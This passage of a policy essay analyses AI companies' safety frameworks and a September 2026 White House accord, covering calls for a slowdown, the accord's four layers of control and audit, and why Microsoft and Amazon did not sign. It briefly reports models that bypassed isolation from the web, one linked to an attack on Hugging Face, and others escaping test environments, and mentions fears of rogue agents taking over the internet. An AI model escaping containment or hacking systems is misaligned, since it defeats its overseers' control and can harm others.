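Google could therefore release the same model as Microsoft for the same reason. But it would first have to acknowledge that the model had reached a dangerous level and, if that level was critical, write a safety case. These steps make the growing danger easier to see but do not stop the companies from adding to it. A fixed limit on total risk would stop them, but a company that adopted one alone might have to withhold its models while its rivals kept releasing theirs. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds partly to reduce this competitive pressure, with outside audits to check that each company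 applies them.

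## Joint commitments in the autumn of 2026

Companies can reduce the pressure from careless rivals by accepting limits together. Several AI executives proposed this in September 2026, and on September 29 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. Google and Meta signed, while Microsoft and Amazon did not. The companies did not split by doctrine, since Google and Amazon both adopted responsible scaling.

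### Calls for a slower pace

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower development. He thought rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months. By that evening, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, as Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

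Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He thought the most feasible agreement with authoritarian states was an international ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

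His plan allowed for only a limited slowdown, because he did not want democracies to lose their lead over China. If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, a slowdown that delayed them by more than eight months would be too long.

Hassabis, one of Google's most senior figures, wrote that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed working through. His endorsement did not commit Google to a particular limit or to resident evaluators. Berkowitz names nobody from Meta, Microsoft or Amazon among those who spoke up that day, though their leaders may have commented elsewhere.

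Two days later, when Microsoft published its draft code of conduct, Mustafa Suleyman told Herrera that it was time for AI companies to coordinate, and that "coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He said people were worried about the pace of progress, but he did not ask for a delay.

Disclosure could still make a slowdown easier to arrange. A company that doesn't know how close its rivals are has to assume they are close, and a trusted third party could compare everyone's models without revealing trade secrets. Suleyman pointed out that nobody had yet identified a neutral third party, defined what resident evaluators would do, set a starting date or settled the details with regulators. Even with all this in place, the third party could only warn people about a dangerous model, while Suleyman's own doctrine requires someone to be able to stop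 it.

Altman had hinted at a coming safety pact between laboratories, and Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft was involved.

### What the accord contains

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch that President Trump held for technology executives. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day. Google therefore did not adopt superintelligence as a goal by signing.

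Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
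2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on what they report.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing at large companies, where internal staff, outside auditors and a board committee each look for what the others missed. For example, when engineers isolate a model from the internet for testing, the internal team looks for ways the model could get online, the outside auditor checks whether the team tried hard enough, and the board committee asks why any known gap is still open after a month.

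This kind of failure had already happened. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the attack on Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic and Meta had also reported models that escaped their test environments. Because the companies already had controls, the accord's most useful additions are the people who check those controls.

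The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

### What it leaves out

The accord has no penalties or timeline, as Stan reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), and it creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that he suggested about ten people would join a committee to watch over the industry and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement.

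The lack of a common standard for the auditors may matter more than the lack of penalties. Accountants check a company's books against rules that apply to every company, but an auditor under the accord would assess whether each company's own controls work. Meta gives 40 percent as an example of how often a model should respond safely when testers try typical tricks on it. If a rival required 95 percent, both companies could meet their own standards and get clean audit reports, even if one model responded unsafely to most attacks and the other to very few. The signatories could agree on a shared standard at their regular meetings, but the accord does not specify what it should be.

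None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or defines when it must stop. Four laboratories had endorsed a slower pace on September 12, but the joint text omitted it 17 days later. American antitrust law may be part of the reason, because executives had previously suggested that companies would need the government's consent to slow down together. Trump had also just dismissed doomsday scenarios as exaggerated, so he was unlikely to sign a limit on the pace of development.

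External auditors are also a weaker check than the resident evaluators Amodei promised, because they depend more on what the company chooses to show them. Evaluators who work in the building can notice problems that nobody has written down.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the principle behind the accord, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Suleyman could agree with this, but he thinks one laboratory's mistake could harm everyone, and the accord does nothing about a company that refuses to sign or that signs but takes no action.

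### Zuckerberg's part

Zuckerberg seems to have been the accord's main author. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan, the conversation was with House Speaker Mike Johnson, and Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

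Zuckerberg had spent much of 2026 resisting stronger oversight. In May, he, Musk and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to shelve an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models, Semafor reported. OpenAI had supported the order. In August, Zuckerberg raised objections with Trump to a proposed national AI regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which relies on Business Insider's account from a White House official. He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but argued that appointees should share Trump's preference for light regulation. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) notes that industry would have run the regulator under either model the White House was considering.

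Given this history, Zuckerberg probably saw the accord partly as an alternative to regulation. He may still have been sincere about audits, since someone can believe in checking models carefully and not want the government to do it. He told reporters that the accord was "a start". Amodei used the same words, but he wanted the accord to lead to limits on the pace of development. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks, who had become an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the accord as an achievement in itself.

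### Why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. Neither company appears to have explained publicly why it did not sign.

According to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), both had signed a pledge in March that new data centers would not raise household electricity bills, so they were not avoiding White House pledges in general. The electricity pledge could affect their costs more directly than a safety accord with no deadline.

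Microsoft is also unlikely to have objected to audits in principle. Suleyman had just called for disclosure to third parties, and Nadella was asking for independent audits within weeks of the lunch. Microsoft might have thought the text too weak, disliked signing a rival's draft or wanted more time to read it. The last explanation is plausible because Zuckerberg had begun thinking about the accord only a week earlier.

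Amazon, unlike Microsoft, had a practical reason not to sign. Andy Jassy is its chief executive, and Bezos may not have wanted to commit the company in Jassy's place. Amazon could also have argued that an accord for frontier developers did not yet concern it because its models were behind the frontier, although Nvidia signed despite being known mainly for its chips.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have joined soon afterwards. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, still listed the original six on October 13. Microsoft does not appear to have signed by early December, and it is less clear whether Amazon has.

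### What a signature shows

| Company | On slowing down in September 2026 | At the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan | Pichai signed |
| Meta | Not among those who spoke on September 12 | Zuckerberg drafted the accord and signed |
| Microsoft | Suleyman called for disclosure to third parties | Nadella attended but did not sign |
| Amazon | Not among those who spoke on September 12 | Bezos attended but did not sign |

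The accord arguably represents real convergence because it addresses a weakness the companies share. Under all four frameworks, people inside the company make the final decision on a release. If a board committee at each company heard directly from outside auditors, the people who build the models would no longer be the only ones judging them. Stelling and colleagues had also found that the gap between good and typical practice was widest in governance.

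A shared structure can also lead to shared rules. Once several companies employ auditors, the auditors can compare methods, and a board that learns a competitor tests more thoroughly may ask why its own company does not. Deutscher notes that the startup AIUC had already published a standard for AI safety audits with input from several prominent AI companies. Legislators who want to require audits would also have a text the industry had already accepted.

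The signatories arguably gave up very little. They already followed several of the accord's practices, and a company that ignores the rest faces no penalty. They also had clear reasons to sign. With the midterm elections approaching, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

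A signature is good evidence of serious intentions only if a company without them would have been less likely to sign. Nothing in this accord seems likely to have deterred such a company. Amodei and Zuckerberg want very different things from regulation, but both could sign because the text does not settle their disagreement.

The signatures on the accord also don't match the companies' existing promises. Microsoft did not sign, though it has the clearest commitment of the four companies to pause development of a model it cannot make safe. Meta signed less than six months after removing its own explicit promise to stop.

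Still, signing has some consequences. Journalists and employees can hold a company to a promise its chief executive made in public, and investors might sue a company that claimed to follow the accord and did not. Voluntary promises have worked before. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks after promising to do so at Seoul. But the Seoul commitments had a deadline and called for a public document, so anyone could see who had kept them. The accord has no deadline, and its auditors report to the board.

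The accord is therefore evidence of convergence in structure, and only for Google and Meta. It would also be evidence about conduct if either company named its auditor, published the auditor's findings or held back a model because of them.

### The months after the lunch

The reports go to boards, so by December 2026 a company could have carried out all four steps or none without the public knowing. The clearest change in practice that autumn came from Anthropic, which delayed training its next models by at least six weeks. The accord did not require the delay, and Amodei had argued for a slower pace before the accord existed.

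Meta did not visibly slow down after Zuckerberg signed the accord. It launched Muse Wonder, its most capable model, 13 days later. The launch did not break the accord, which sets no pace, and Meta may have had outside evaluators examine the model first.

Three days after that launch, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The accord's signatories committed to monitoring their models in deployment and making sure the models do not hack other systems. Meta can do this for Muse Wonder but not for other people's copies of Muse Spark. An auditor would have to decide whether Meta's responsibility ends when someone downloads the model, and the four layers do not settle this question.
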